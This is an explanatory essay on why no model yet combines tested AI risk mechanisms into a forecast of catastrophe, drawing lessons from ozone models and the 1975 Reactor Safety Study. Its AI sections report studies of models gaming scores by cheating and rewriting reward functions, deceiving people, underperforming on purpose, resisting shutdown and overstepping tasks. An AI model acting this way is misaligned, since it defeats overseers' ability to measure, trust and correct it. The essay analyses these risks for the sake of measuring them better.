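# Why no model yet combines tested AI risk mechanisms into a prediction of catastrophe

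## Tested mechanisms of AI risk and the missing step to a forecast

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways that nobody can stop. Safety engineering defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI, taking it from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product-safety standards. The threshold at which severe harm counts as catastrophic is partly a convention. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, sets it at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

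Experiments on AI systems can measure how often a behavior occurs without estimating the harm it would cause. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes the rate at which AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) cheat on ordinary work. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. This result is useful for understanding Gemini 4 Neon, but it doesn't measure deaths or financial losses, and it isn't the probability of anything outside those scenarios. Touzet and colleagues similarly regard scores on tests of ability as inputs to a risk model, not as its output.

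Cheating of this sort is a *mechanism*, a causal process that could contribute to harm and that researchers can study by itself. A *component test* is an experiment that measures one mechanism or capability in isolation. Making a forecast from component tests requires an *integrating model*, which combines the separately measured mechanisms with how they interact and what drives them to compute an outcome that nobody has yet observed. Atmospheric scientists had such a model for ozone loss, but AI researchers have no accepted equivalent.

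### Loss of control, capability and propensity

Much of the experimental work bears on *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside human control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could lead to human extinction. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreement to three conditions, all of which would have to be met. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them that way. People would also have to deploy the systems where they had the opportunity to do so, for instance with access to cloud computing or permission to make financial transactions.

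Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. The two can vary independently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models hacking tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters while staying within fixed rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time, but the more capable models did not try more often. AISI explains that this behaviour depends on the details of training, not only on raw ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure will use dangerous tools, similarly found that general capability and safety propensity were largely unrelated.

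A forecast of harm depends on an AI system's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities (what it can do), because a dangerous capability does no harm if it is never used. Propensities are harder to measure, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes the lag in measuring them to the lack of a proper formal model. Capability tests already have such a model in item response theory, a statistical method that relates a test-taker's ability to the difficulty of each question. The paper extends that method, creating a basic tool for measuring propensities that is about as old as the current generation of models, and tries it on four propensities, including risk aversion.

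Five behaviours come up again and again in the experiments:

- *Reward hacking* is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, so as to get the score without doing what the designer intended.
- *Strategic deception* is inducing false beliefs in people or in other models in order to bring about some outcome.
- *Situational awareness* is a model's ability to access and use knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including whether it is in a test.
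- *Self-preservation* is resistance to shutdown.
- *Autonomous replication* is the ability to create and maintain copies of itself without human help.

### How good the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the experiments behind these claims. They considered eight properties that published threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. These are the five behaviours above, agency (planning and acting autonomously), persuasion, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards. They chose 19 studies, some of which bear on more than one property, giving 25 study-property pairs.

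Three authors independently rated every pair on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure rather than, for example, memorised answers. Content validity is whether it covers the whole of that property. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test setting. The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority view became the score. A study with any "insufficient" score counted as speculative. Among the rest, a study with at least two "reasonable" scores made the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on its result, and a study with fewer made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

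Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They also worked out how each property would fare if the raters had been stricter or more generous:

| Property | Study-property pairs | Verdict | With stricter raters | With more generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
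| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

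Strategic deception has the broadest support and is the only property that stays at "weakly plausible" under strict scoring, but most of the experiments used prompts that pushed the model towards deceiving. In a reward-hacking experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, though in fewer than 1% of trials. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour, and it is unclear whether ordinary training would ever produce it.

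Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the two studies of it disagree. Pan and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the ability, while Black and colleagues (2025) found that models fell short on the sub-tasks it would require. The evidence on situational awareness was negative on balance. A model that recognises a test question may have seen it during training, and the study that dealt best with this problem, Phuong and colleagues (2025), found that models failed. It is the only one of the 25 pairs rated "highly" in either direction.

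No study had high external validity. Uuk and colleagues rated 24 of the 25 pairs "proceed with caution" on this measure and the other "insufficient". They suspect the problem is permanent for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible experimenter would, for example, let a model try to copy itself across the real internet.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much the test setting can matter. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating was 33.0% at baseline and fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, although four of the models cheated more after the warnings. Using a cheating rate in a forecast would require knowing what instructions people will actually give their agents, which the experiment can't show.

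### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues use "plausible" to grade the strength and direction of the evidence, and they state that it is not an estimate of probability. They would grade a property as "weakly plausible" if all the tests for it were artificial, even if every advanced model had it. They preferred to grade evidence because most of the experimental papers don't discuss probabilities, and exact figures would have been hard to justify. They treat weak evidence as a reason to look for better evidence and warn against using it to dismiss the risk.

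The grading is also fairly coarse. The three raters chose "proceed with caution" in 78.7% of their individual ratings, so "weakly plausible" was close to the default result for any study with a positive finding. All three agreed on 60% of the 75 scores. Their agreement beyond chance was only fair by one common statistic (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), but substantial (0.67) by another that handles lopsided ratings better. The verdicts were weak even though the raters picked studies partly for their influence, which probably favours dramatic positive results.

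The bigger problem is the assessment's age. It covers systems available only up to mid-2025, and its verdict on situational awareness no longer holds. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Newer evidence on deception comes from *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and some form of deception. These cases help show whether such behaviour happens, but they don't give its rate, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. METR's broader conclusion about agents inside four leading AI companies is again about plausibility. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a small deployment of their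 own without human knowledge.

### Weak components and no rule for combining them

Findings like these cannot yet be turned into a probability of catastrophe, for two reasons that discussions of AI risk often conflate. First, each measurement is a doubtful guide to what systems will do in the world. Second, even if every measurement were sound, nobody knows how to combine them to predict an outcome.

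Part of the weakness arises because evaluators design most tests to be repeatable and to allow comparison between AI models, which favours simple, controlled conditions. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that a risk model needs quantities that reflect adaptive opponents, varied settings, and long sequences of steps involving both people and machines. An accurate test can therefore fail to measure the quantities a risk model needs.

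Uuk and colleagues did not combine their eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control, because the threat models present the properties as necessary without showing that all of them together would be enough, and because "no validated model specifies how they combine". Their rating of "weakly plausible" for loss of control as a whole summarizes the evidence on each property. They list the lack of a model of joint effects as a limitation, and add that rating the properties one at a time could understate or overstate the risk.

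As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe required three conditions, and flawless experiments had put the chance of each at 10%. The chance of all three would be one in a thousand if the conditions were independent, one in ten if they always occurred together, and zero if any two excluded each other. Even exact estimates for each condition would therefore leave the combined chance anywhere from zero to one in ten. If the conditions were instead known to be independent, but the chance of each could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the combined chance would range from one in a million to one in a thousand. Better tests of the separate conditions would narrow this second range, but reducing the uncertainty about dependence would require testing the conditions together.

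Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that modellers can rarely justify this because AI capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Dropping the assumption means considering many possible correlations. Five parameters make ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters make 45. The eight properties in the loss-of-control assessment make 28 pairs, and effects that need three properties at once would add to that number.

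The mechanisms also make one another harder to measure. A model that recognises a test can underperform on purpose, and Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. Reward hacking inflates scores. In the baseline runs that Kouremetis audited, models passed 41.5% of the hacking tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The error in measuring one component can therefore depend on the level of another. When it does, the two obstacles are not fully separate, because correcting the capability score requires some account of how capability, awareness and cheating interact.

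Several existing methods could be used to combine the mechanisms. Engineers use fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that would cause it, and statisticians use Bayesian networks, which link variables by conditional probabilities. Some AI researchers have begun to score loss-of-control risk from motive, capability and evasion of monitoring. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which structure suits which kind of AI risk, and if two groups modelled the same scenario with different structures, even comparing their results would be difficult.

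## How ozone models turned reaction rates into a forecast of ozone loss

Atmospheric scientists in the 1970s also had separate measurements but could not run a controlled experiment on the stratosphere, the layer of air roughly 10 to 50 km up that holds most of the world's ozone. Wofsy and Logan, in *Recent Developments in Stratospheric Photochemistry* (1982), give the lack of such experiments as one reason researchers had to rely on simulations. Ozone researchers did agree, though, on how to combine their measurements. Groups with different models could run the same case, compare answers and work out why they differed.

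Ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of the ozone. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out. They last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms.

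### The chlorine cycle

Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine atom unchanged. Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom can then repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

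The speed of each step equals a rate constant, k, multiplied by the concentrations of the two reacting gases. For the second step, this is k × [ClO] × [O], where square brackets mean concentration. Chemists measure k in the laboratory by mixing the two gases and timing how quickly they disappear. They have to repeat the measurement at low temperatures because k changes with temperature. The second step usually limits the speed of the whole cycle because it is slower, since the stratosphere contains far fewer free oxygen atoms than ozone molecules.

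Other reactions interrupt the cycle. Chlorine atoms react with methane to form hydrochloric acid (HCl), and chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these products reservoirs because they hold chlorine in a form that does not attack ozone. Hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment of water, releases chlorine from hydrochloric acid. How much ozone a given amount of chlorine destroys therefore depends on several other gases, and chemists could not have calculated it from the two rate constants of the chlorine cycle alone.

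### The continuity equation

The models combined all these reactions by keeping accounts for every gas at every altitude. The accounts take the form of a continuity equation, in which change equals production minus loss minus net transport:

∂n/∂t = P − L·n − ∂Φ/∂z

Here n is the number of molecules of the gas in a cubic centimetre of air, and ∂n/∂t is how fast that number changes. P is the number of new molecules that reactions and sunlight create in that volume each second. L is the fraction of the gas that reactions and sunlight destroy each second, so L·n is the number of molecules lost. Φ is the upward flow of the gas through a square centimetre each second, and z is altitude. The last term, ∂Φ/∂z, is the difference between what leaves a thin layer of air at the top and what enters at the bottom.

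Most of the 1970s models were one-dimensional: they included altitude but not latitude or longitude. They replaced all winds with a single process called eddy diffusion, in which a gas spreads from altitudes where it makes up a larger share of the air to those where it makes up a smaller share. A coefficient, K, sets the speed. Modellers chose K to reproduce the observed spread of other gases, mostly at northern mid-latitudes, according to *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO's) 1985 ozone assessment. Molina and Rowland used values of 3,000 to 10,000 square centimetres per second. By a rule of thumb (distance squared divided by K), a gas would take between three and ten years to spread through 10 km of air.

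A forecast then involved these steps:

1. The modeller assumed a path for CFC emissions, such as constant output at the 1974 rate, and fixed the amounts of other gases at ground level.
2. The model calculated how much ultraviolet light reached each altitude, given the oxygen and ozone overhead. Combined with laboratory measurements of how strongly CFCs absorb that light, this gave the rate at which they broke apart.
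3. For every gas in every layer, the model calculated production and loss from the rate constants.
4. Eddy diffusion moved gases between the layers.
5. The model updated all the concentrations and repeated the calculation, either for a set number of years or until nothing changed any more (the steady state).
6. The modeller ran the same calculation without CFCs, added up the ozone from the ground to the top of the atmosphere in each run, and compared the totals.

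A model has to solve the equations together, because the reaction that removes one gas often produces another. There are also feedbacks. For example, ozone blocks some of the light that breaks up CFCs, so losing ozone at one altitude changes the chemistry below it.

### Eventual burden under constant emissions

The accounting is easiest to follow for the total mass of CFCs in the atmosphere, ignoring altitude. Let B be that mass, E the emissions per year, and τ the average lifetime of a molecule in years. Then

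dB/dt = E − B/τ

The mass stops growing when the two terms on the right are equal, at B = E × τ. In 1972 the world produced about 0.8 million tonnes of the two main CFCs. Molina and Rowland estimated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years. With a lifetime of 100 years, the mass would eventually reach 80 million tonnes. The atmosphere at the time contained about 4 million tonnes, or five years' worth of production, so the mass would grow 20-fold even without any increase in emissions. Lifetimes of 40 and 150 years give 8-fold and 30-fold increases, close to their published range of 10 to 30 times.

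With the 100-year lifetime, the amount in the atmosphere would grow slowly, to about 24 million tonnes after 30 years and 52 million after a century. If all emissions stopped after the first 30 years, about three quarters of the 24 million tonnes would remain 30 years later. Anyone who waited for clear evidence of damage would therefore have had to live with the damage for decades, so even a rough forecast was useful.

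### The forecasts from 1974 to 1985

In their 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland compared chlorine from CFCs with nitric oxide from high-flying aircraft. They calculated that, at steady state, CFCs would release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Earlier work had estimated that the same flow of nitric oxide would cut ozone by 6%, and chlorine could be considerably more efficient at destroying ozone. The paper doesn't give a percentage for ozone loss from CFCs, although Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a critical magazine history, credits Molina and Rowland with forecasting a 7% to 13% decline over a century.

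Official assessments gave the predicted ozone loss as a percentage. According to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977), the US Academy released two reports on 13 September 1976, one on the atmospheric chemistry and one on the environmental effects. The following year, a NASA workshop divided the subject into laboratory measurements, ozone trends, measurements of minor gases and particles, and two kinds of model. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that the Academy estimated in 1976 that 7.5% of ozone would eventually be lost, and in 1979 that 16.5% would be, half of it within 30 years. A British government report of the time said such estimates were of doubtful significance because understanding was so limited.

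The Academy's next update, *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (National Research Council, 1982), drew on a 1981 WMO and NASA workshop. Johnston and colleagues give the workshop assessment's range for ozone loss as 5% to 9%, and the Academy's 1984 figure as 2% to 4%.

Differences in assumed emissions can blur comparisons between assessments. A cleaner record comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which repeated one calculation roughly every year with the latest chemistry and always assumed constant emissions at the 1974 rate. Johnston and colleagues report the results, which appear in the last column here:

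| Year | Assessment | Eventual ozone loss in the assessment | Eventual loss in the Livermore model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | | | 14% |
| 1976 | Academy | 7.5% | |
| 1977 | | | 7% |
| 1979 | Academy | 16.5% | 19% |
| 1981 | WMO (used by the Academy in 1982) | 5–9% | 5% |
| 1984 | Academy | 2–4% | 4% |
| 1985 | WMO | 5–9% | 7% |

The Livermore model's predicted ozone loss fell from 19% to 4% in five years, while the model remained a one-dimensional column with eddy diffusion. Those predictions always showed a loss, but for a fleet of high-flying aircraft the same model predicted a 10% loss in 1974, a 4% gain in 1978 and a 7% loss in 1981.

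Johnston and colleagues attribute most of the swings after 1977 to hydroxyl and related compounds, rather than to revised rate constants for chlorine. Hydroxyl makes CFCs more destructive to ozone in two ways. It releases chlorine from hydrochloric acid, and it converts nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid, leaving less nitrogen dioxide to bind chlorine in inactive compounds. Because aircraft emit nitrogen oxides, this conversion also explains why the aircraft forecast tended to show less ozone loss when the CFC forecast showed more.

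The predicted ozone loss dropped after 1979 as experiments led to modest corrections in the rates of a few slow reactions. Hydroxyl turned out to react with nitric acid faster at low temperatures than chemists had thought, and other experiments revised the rates for a related acid. With the new rates, Wofsy and Logan calculated about a third as much hydroxyl at an altitude of 20 km, in the lower stratosphere. Their equations make chlorine monoxide, an active form of chlorine, roughly proportional to the square of hydroxyl, so a threefold cut in hydroxyl should reduce chlorine monoxide about ninefold. The full model gave a reduction of nearly tenfold.

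Some apparent reversals came from different assumptions about the future. *Reason* includes the Academy's 1984 conclusion that total ozone might increase in a history of wildly fluctuating predictions. A model could forecast more ozone even with chlorine destroying it, because in the 1985 calculations chlorine's effect depended heavily on what else people added to the air. With chlorine at 8 parts per billion, the Livermore model gave a 5.7% loss if nothing else changed. Doubling methane and adding 20% more nitrous oxide reduced the loss to 2.8%. Also doubling carbon dioxide, which cools the stratosphere and so slows the reactions that destroy ozone, turned the loss into a 0.2% gain.

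### What researchers could check before the harm appeared

To forecast the percentage of ozone that would be lost, the models calculated dozens of intermediate quantities, some of which scientists could measure straight away. Measurements in the early 1970s had already found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere in amounts roughly equal to everything industry had ever made. This supported the first step in the argument, that nothing near the ground was removing CFCs quickly.

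Chlorine monoxide was a more demanding test because it is the form in which chlorine takes part in the slow step of the cycle. Instruments measured it in the stratosphere from 1976. Below 25 km, the models behind the Academy's 1979 report predicted more than ten times the measured amount, and only a fifth to a half of the measured nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide. McConnell and Evans had pointed out in 1978 that too much hydroxyl in the models would explain both discrepancies and could strongly affect the ozone forecast. The measurements had therefore exposed a problem with the 16.5% forecast before the laboratory results of 1981 explained it. Using the new rates, Wofsy and Logan found very good agreement with summer measurements of chlorine monoxide between 25 and 35 km. The test was still incomplete because nobody had measured hydroxyl below 30 km.

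Measurements like these could also narrow the range of forecasts before the predicted ozone loss occurred. Stolarski and Douglass, whose work Johnston and colleagues describe, used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and computes the result. In 329 runs, the average ozone loss was 6.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so almost no loss was well within the range. They then discarded every run that disagreed with measurements of nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide and chlorine monoxide at 25 km. With nearly the same emissions, the remaining 125 runs gave an average loss of 3.0% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

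The models also indicated where to look for early damage. In the 1985 comparison, most of them predicted that constant emissions would destroy about 60% of the ozone at 40 km. The predicted loss for the whole column was only 5% to 9%, because relatively little ozone is that high up. The prediction for 40 km was also much more certain. In a Livermore Monte Carlo study with more chlorine, the standard deviation was 13% of the predicted loss at 40 km but 75% of the predicted loss for the column. The column loss was less certain partly because the model predicted that ozone would increase at 20 km while decreasing higher up. A satellite record of the upper stratosphere could therefore test the theory better than a record of total ozone, although total ozone is what protects people.

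In 1985 researchers reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, and the losses later reached as much as 70%. The models had forecast a gradual global decline. They had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. These reactions convert the reservoirs (hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate) back into active chlorine. Molina and Rowland had noted in 1974 that they considered only reactions between gases. Johnston and colleagues had listed the reaction between the two reservoirs as potentially important but unproven, since it was slow in air but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment. Without a reliable rate, modellers left it out. The Monte Carlo studies couldn't reveal the omission because every run varied the rates of the same list of reactions, so their error ranges covered only the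 reactions on that list.

### Six requirements for an integrating model

Six features let the ozone models turn laboratory measurements into a forecast: defined quantities, measured laws of change, a rule for combining them, external inputs, an output in units of harm, and intermediate results that could be checked early. The Antarctic losses show that a model can have all six and still miss something large, but if a model lacks one, somebody must fill the gap with judgement.

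*Defined quantities* are the variables the model tracks. A concentration of chlorine monoxide in molecules per cubic centimetre means the same thing in a laboratory flask, at 30 km altitude and in a computer model. The counterpart for AI would be scales for capability, propensity and opportunity that mean the same thing across AI systems, and in tests as in ordinary use.

*Measured laws of change* specify how fast one quantity changes when others do. Chemists know how a rate constant varies with temperature, so they can apply it in places where they have never measured it. An AI equivalent would be a measured relationship showing how, say, the rate of deception changes with training, capability and instructions. The rate measured in one test is only one point in that relationship.

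The continuity equation was the *rule of combination*. It rests on the fact that molecules don't appear or vanish without a cause, so nobody had to guess how the reactions added up. Transport was the weaker part of the rule, and the way models represented it affected their forecasts. Cicerone (1983) and colleagues found that ozone loss was far from proportional to the chlorine added, and that over a limited range more chlorine might even increase ozone. The 1985 comparison suggests that much of this departure from proportionality came from using only one dimension. When one group doubled the added chlorine from 7 to 14 parts per billion, the average ozone loss per unit of added chlorine rose by 63% in its one-dimensional model but by only 3% in its two-dimensional model, which included latitude. A prediction of AI catastrophe would need a tested rule for how capabilities, propensities and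 safeguards act together. That rule might rest on logic rather than physics, as it did in studies of nuclear reactor accidents.

*External inputs* are quantities that a model uses but does not calculate. Modellers could not work out future CFC emissions from chemistry, so they ran separate cases with emissions constant, growing by 1.5% a year and growing by 3% a year. The calculated increase in CFCs over 80 years varied by a factor of three, depending on estimates of industrial growth. For a model of AI risk, the corresponding inputs would be deployment and competition, including how many systems people run, what permissions they give them, and how far commercial or military rivalry shortens testing.

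An *output in units of harm* lets people compare the forecast with the cost of preventing the harm. The National Research Council's 1982 report had a separate committee on biological effects to connect ozone loss to harm. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a given percentage fall in ozone increases ultraviolet light at the ground by about twice that percentage, and the 1982 report expected 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for each 1% of ozone lost. If cases rise in proportion, a 7% loss would mean 84,000 to 210,000 more. For AI, the output would be a probability of a stated number of deaths or amount of financial damage over a stated period.

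Chlorine monoxide is the best example of *intermediate results that can be checked early*. The size and direction of the error affected confidence in the forecast and also pointed to hydroxyl as the part of the model to fix. A model of AI risk would similarly have to predict something people can count well before a catastrophe, such as how many times deployed agents exceed their permissions per million tasks. METR's catalogue of incidents can't yet provide that test because it doesn't give a rate.

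## How the Reactor Safety Study combined component failure rates

Ozone modellers could use a physical law to add up their reactions, but no single set of equations covers the pumps, valves, wiring and human operators in a nuclear power plant. In the early 1970s, engineers nevertheless estimated the chance of reactor accidents that had never happened at a commercial US plant, by working out which combinations of small failures would lead to a large one and how likely each combination was. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

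Earlier estimates of accident probability relied on opinion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 government report calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The probability it gave, about one in a million per reactor per year, came from a poll of experts. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

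In 1972 the AEC appointed Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a better estimate. According to a short history by the NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing their risks with those of other disasters. Rasmussen's team of 60 spent three years and about $4 million on the work. They analysed two plants in detail, one for each main US reactor type.

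### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it melts if the cooling fails for long enough. The team concluded that only melted fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity, which gave them a single event to look for.

An *event tree* starts with a first failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Engineers then draw a *fault tree* for each system's failure, tracing its causes back to parts whose failure rates they know.

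The study illustrates a fault tree with a plant's emergency power supply. The safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current for their controls, so losing either one disables them. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing emergency power is the sum, about 2 in 1,000. Alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators, so it fails only if both sources do. If the grid has a 2% chance of failing, the diesels have a 5% chance, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is the product, 1 in 1,000.

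The result then goes into an event tree. Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and that emergency cooling fails in 8 of every 1,000 cases in which it has power:

| After the pipe breaks | Outcome | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling both work | Core stays intact | About 990 in a million |
| Power works, cooling fails | Core melts | About 8 in a million |
| Power fails, so cooling cannot run | Core melts | About 2 in a million |

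Adding the last two rows gives a core-melt probability of 1 in 100,000 per year from this kind of pipe break. The study combines failure rates using logic, so its estimate is only as reliable as the engineers' knowledge of how the components depend on one another.

The full trees for one of the two reactors contained about 130,000 sequences. The team removed those that made no physical sense, such as those with pumps running without electricity, which left about 650. They then dropped sequences that were much less likely than others with similar consequences, leaving 78.

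A few hundred reactor-years of experience were too little to estimate failure rates for most of the parts, so the team also used records from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants. For most of the rates, the high end of the range was 10 to 100 times the low end, and the team used Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through the trees. People were often less reliable than the equipment. In some circumstances, the team put the chance that an operator would forget to open a valve at 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 that the valve would be stuck shut.

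### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying failure rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. For example, a cooling system might need only one of its two pumps, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, or 100 times as often.

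Adding a third pump would reduce the estimate that assumes independent failures to 1 in a billion. But if the shared cause can stop all three pumps, the real figure stays at about 1 in 10,000. Testing each pump by itself would not reveal the shared cause.

Rasmussen's team called these *common mode failures* and considered them the most uncertain part of the work. They found, for example, that debris from a broken flywheel on a main coolant pump could disable part of the emergency cooling when a burst pipe made it necessary. In the controls that start the water sprays inside the containment building, hardware faults accounted for 61% of the chance that one channel would fail, but only 6% of the chance that both would. Human mistakes that affected both channels, such as miscalibrating several sensors, contributed far more to the chance of both failing.

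The event trees made the search for shared causes manageable. Of the 78 remaining sequences, 51 involved the failure of no more than one safety system, so shared causes between systems could matter in only 27. The team attributed this reduction to how tightly reactor systems depend on one another, and warned that it might not occur with other technologies.

Earlier fault-tree studies had often put the chance of a system failing at around 1 in 100 million, which contradicted experience. Most of the NRC study's figures were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. For the two systems with enough operating data, the predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within about a factor of two. Like the checks ozone researchers had made, this comparison tested intermediate results. It supported the failure rates for those two systems, but not the final estimate of harm.

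### The core-melt estimate and the Lewis review

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about once in 3,300. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, the central estimate meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

To estimate the harm from core melts, the team analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. They estimated that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term. The chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards was 1 in 100 million per reactor per year, or 1 in a million per year for 100 reactors. In the executive summary, the team pointed out that this was also the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in a US city.

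Comparisons like this drew strong criticism. After Representative Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the executive summary, the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, September 1978) praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to the NRC's history, and criticised the summary's "soothing tones". Lewis explained the main objection on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The group was sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, though it had no reason to think they had overstated or understated the risk itself.

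In a January 1979 policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it did not abandon the method (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study*, 1979).

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed with part of the review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most. The two positions partly address different questions, because a central estimate can be about right even if its error range is much too narrow.

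### What Three Mile Island confirmed

Two months after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened and stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped.

The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's ranking of dangers. For the same general type of reactor, the team had estimated that small leaks contributed almost seven times as much to the chance of a core melt as large pipe breaks. They had also given human error a large role and assumed that relief valves would fail to close about once in every 100 openings. The limited harm to the public fitted their conclusion that a melted core would usually cause few deaths. However, they had expected molten fuel to eventually break through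 the containment building, and in the accident it never left the reactor vessel.

US commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The central estimate implies about a 2% chance of at least one core melt in that time, and the upper bound about 11%. The accident was therefore some evidence that the central estimate was too low, but a single accident could not prove it. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study's prediction with a larger record that included foreign and US Navy reactors, and concluded that the predicted core-melt frequency could not be too low. The paper appeared before inspections in the mid-1980s showed how much of the Three Mile Island core had melted.

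A shared cause can make equipment fail at several reactors as well as within one. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out backup power at several reactors, and three cores melted. Rasmussen's team had judged tidal waves unlikely to affect the overall risk from US plants. They had also multiplied their results for one reactor by 100 to cover 100 reactors, which gives the average number of melted cores but not the chance that several will melt together.

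Engineers kept using the method, now called *probabilistic risk assessment*. According to an NRC fact sheet, it plays a major role in US nuclear regulation, alongside engineering judgement. A fault tree can show which valve or procedure to improve even if the total probability is doubtful.

### What reactors had that AI lacks

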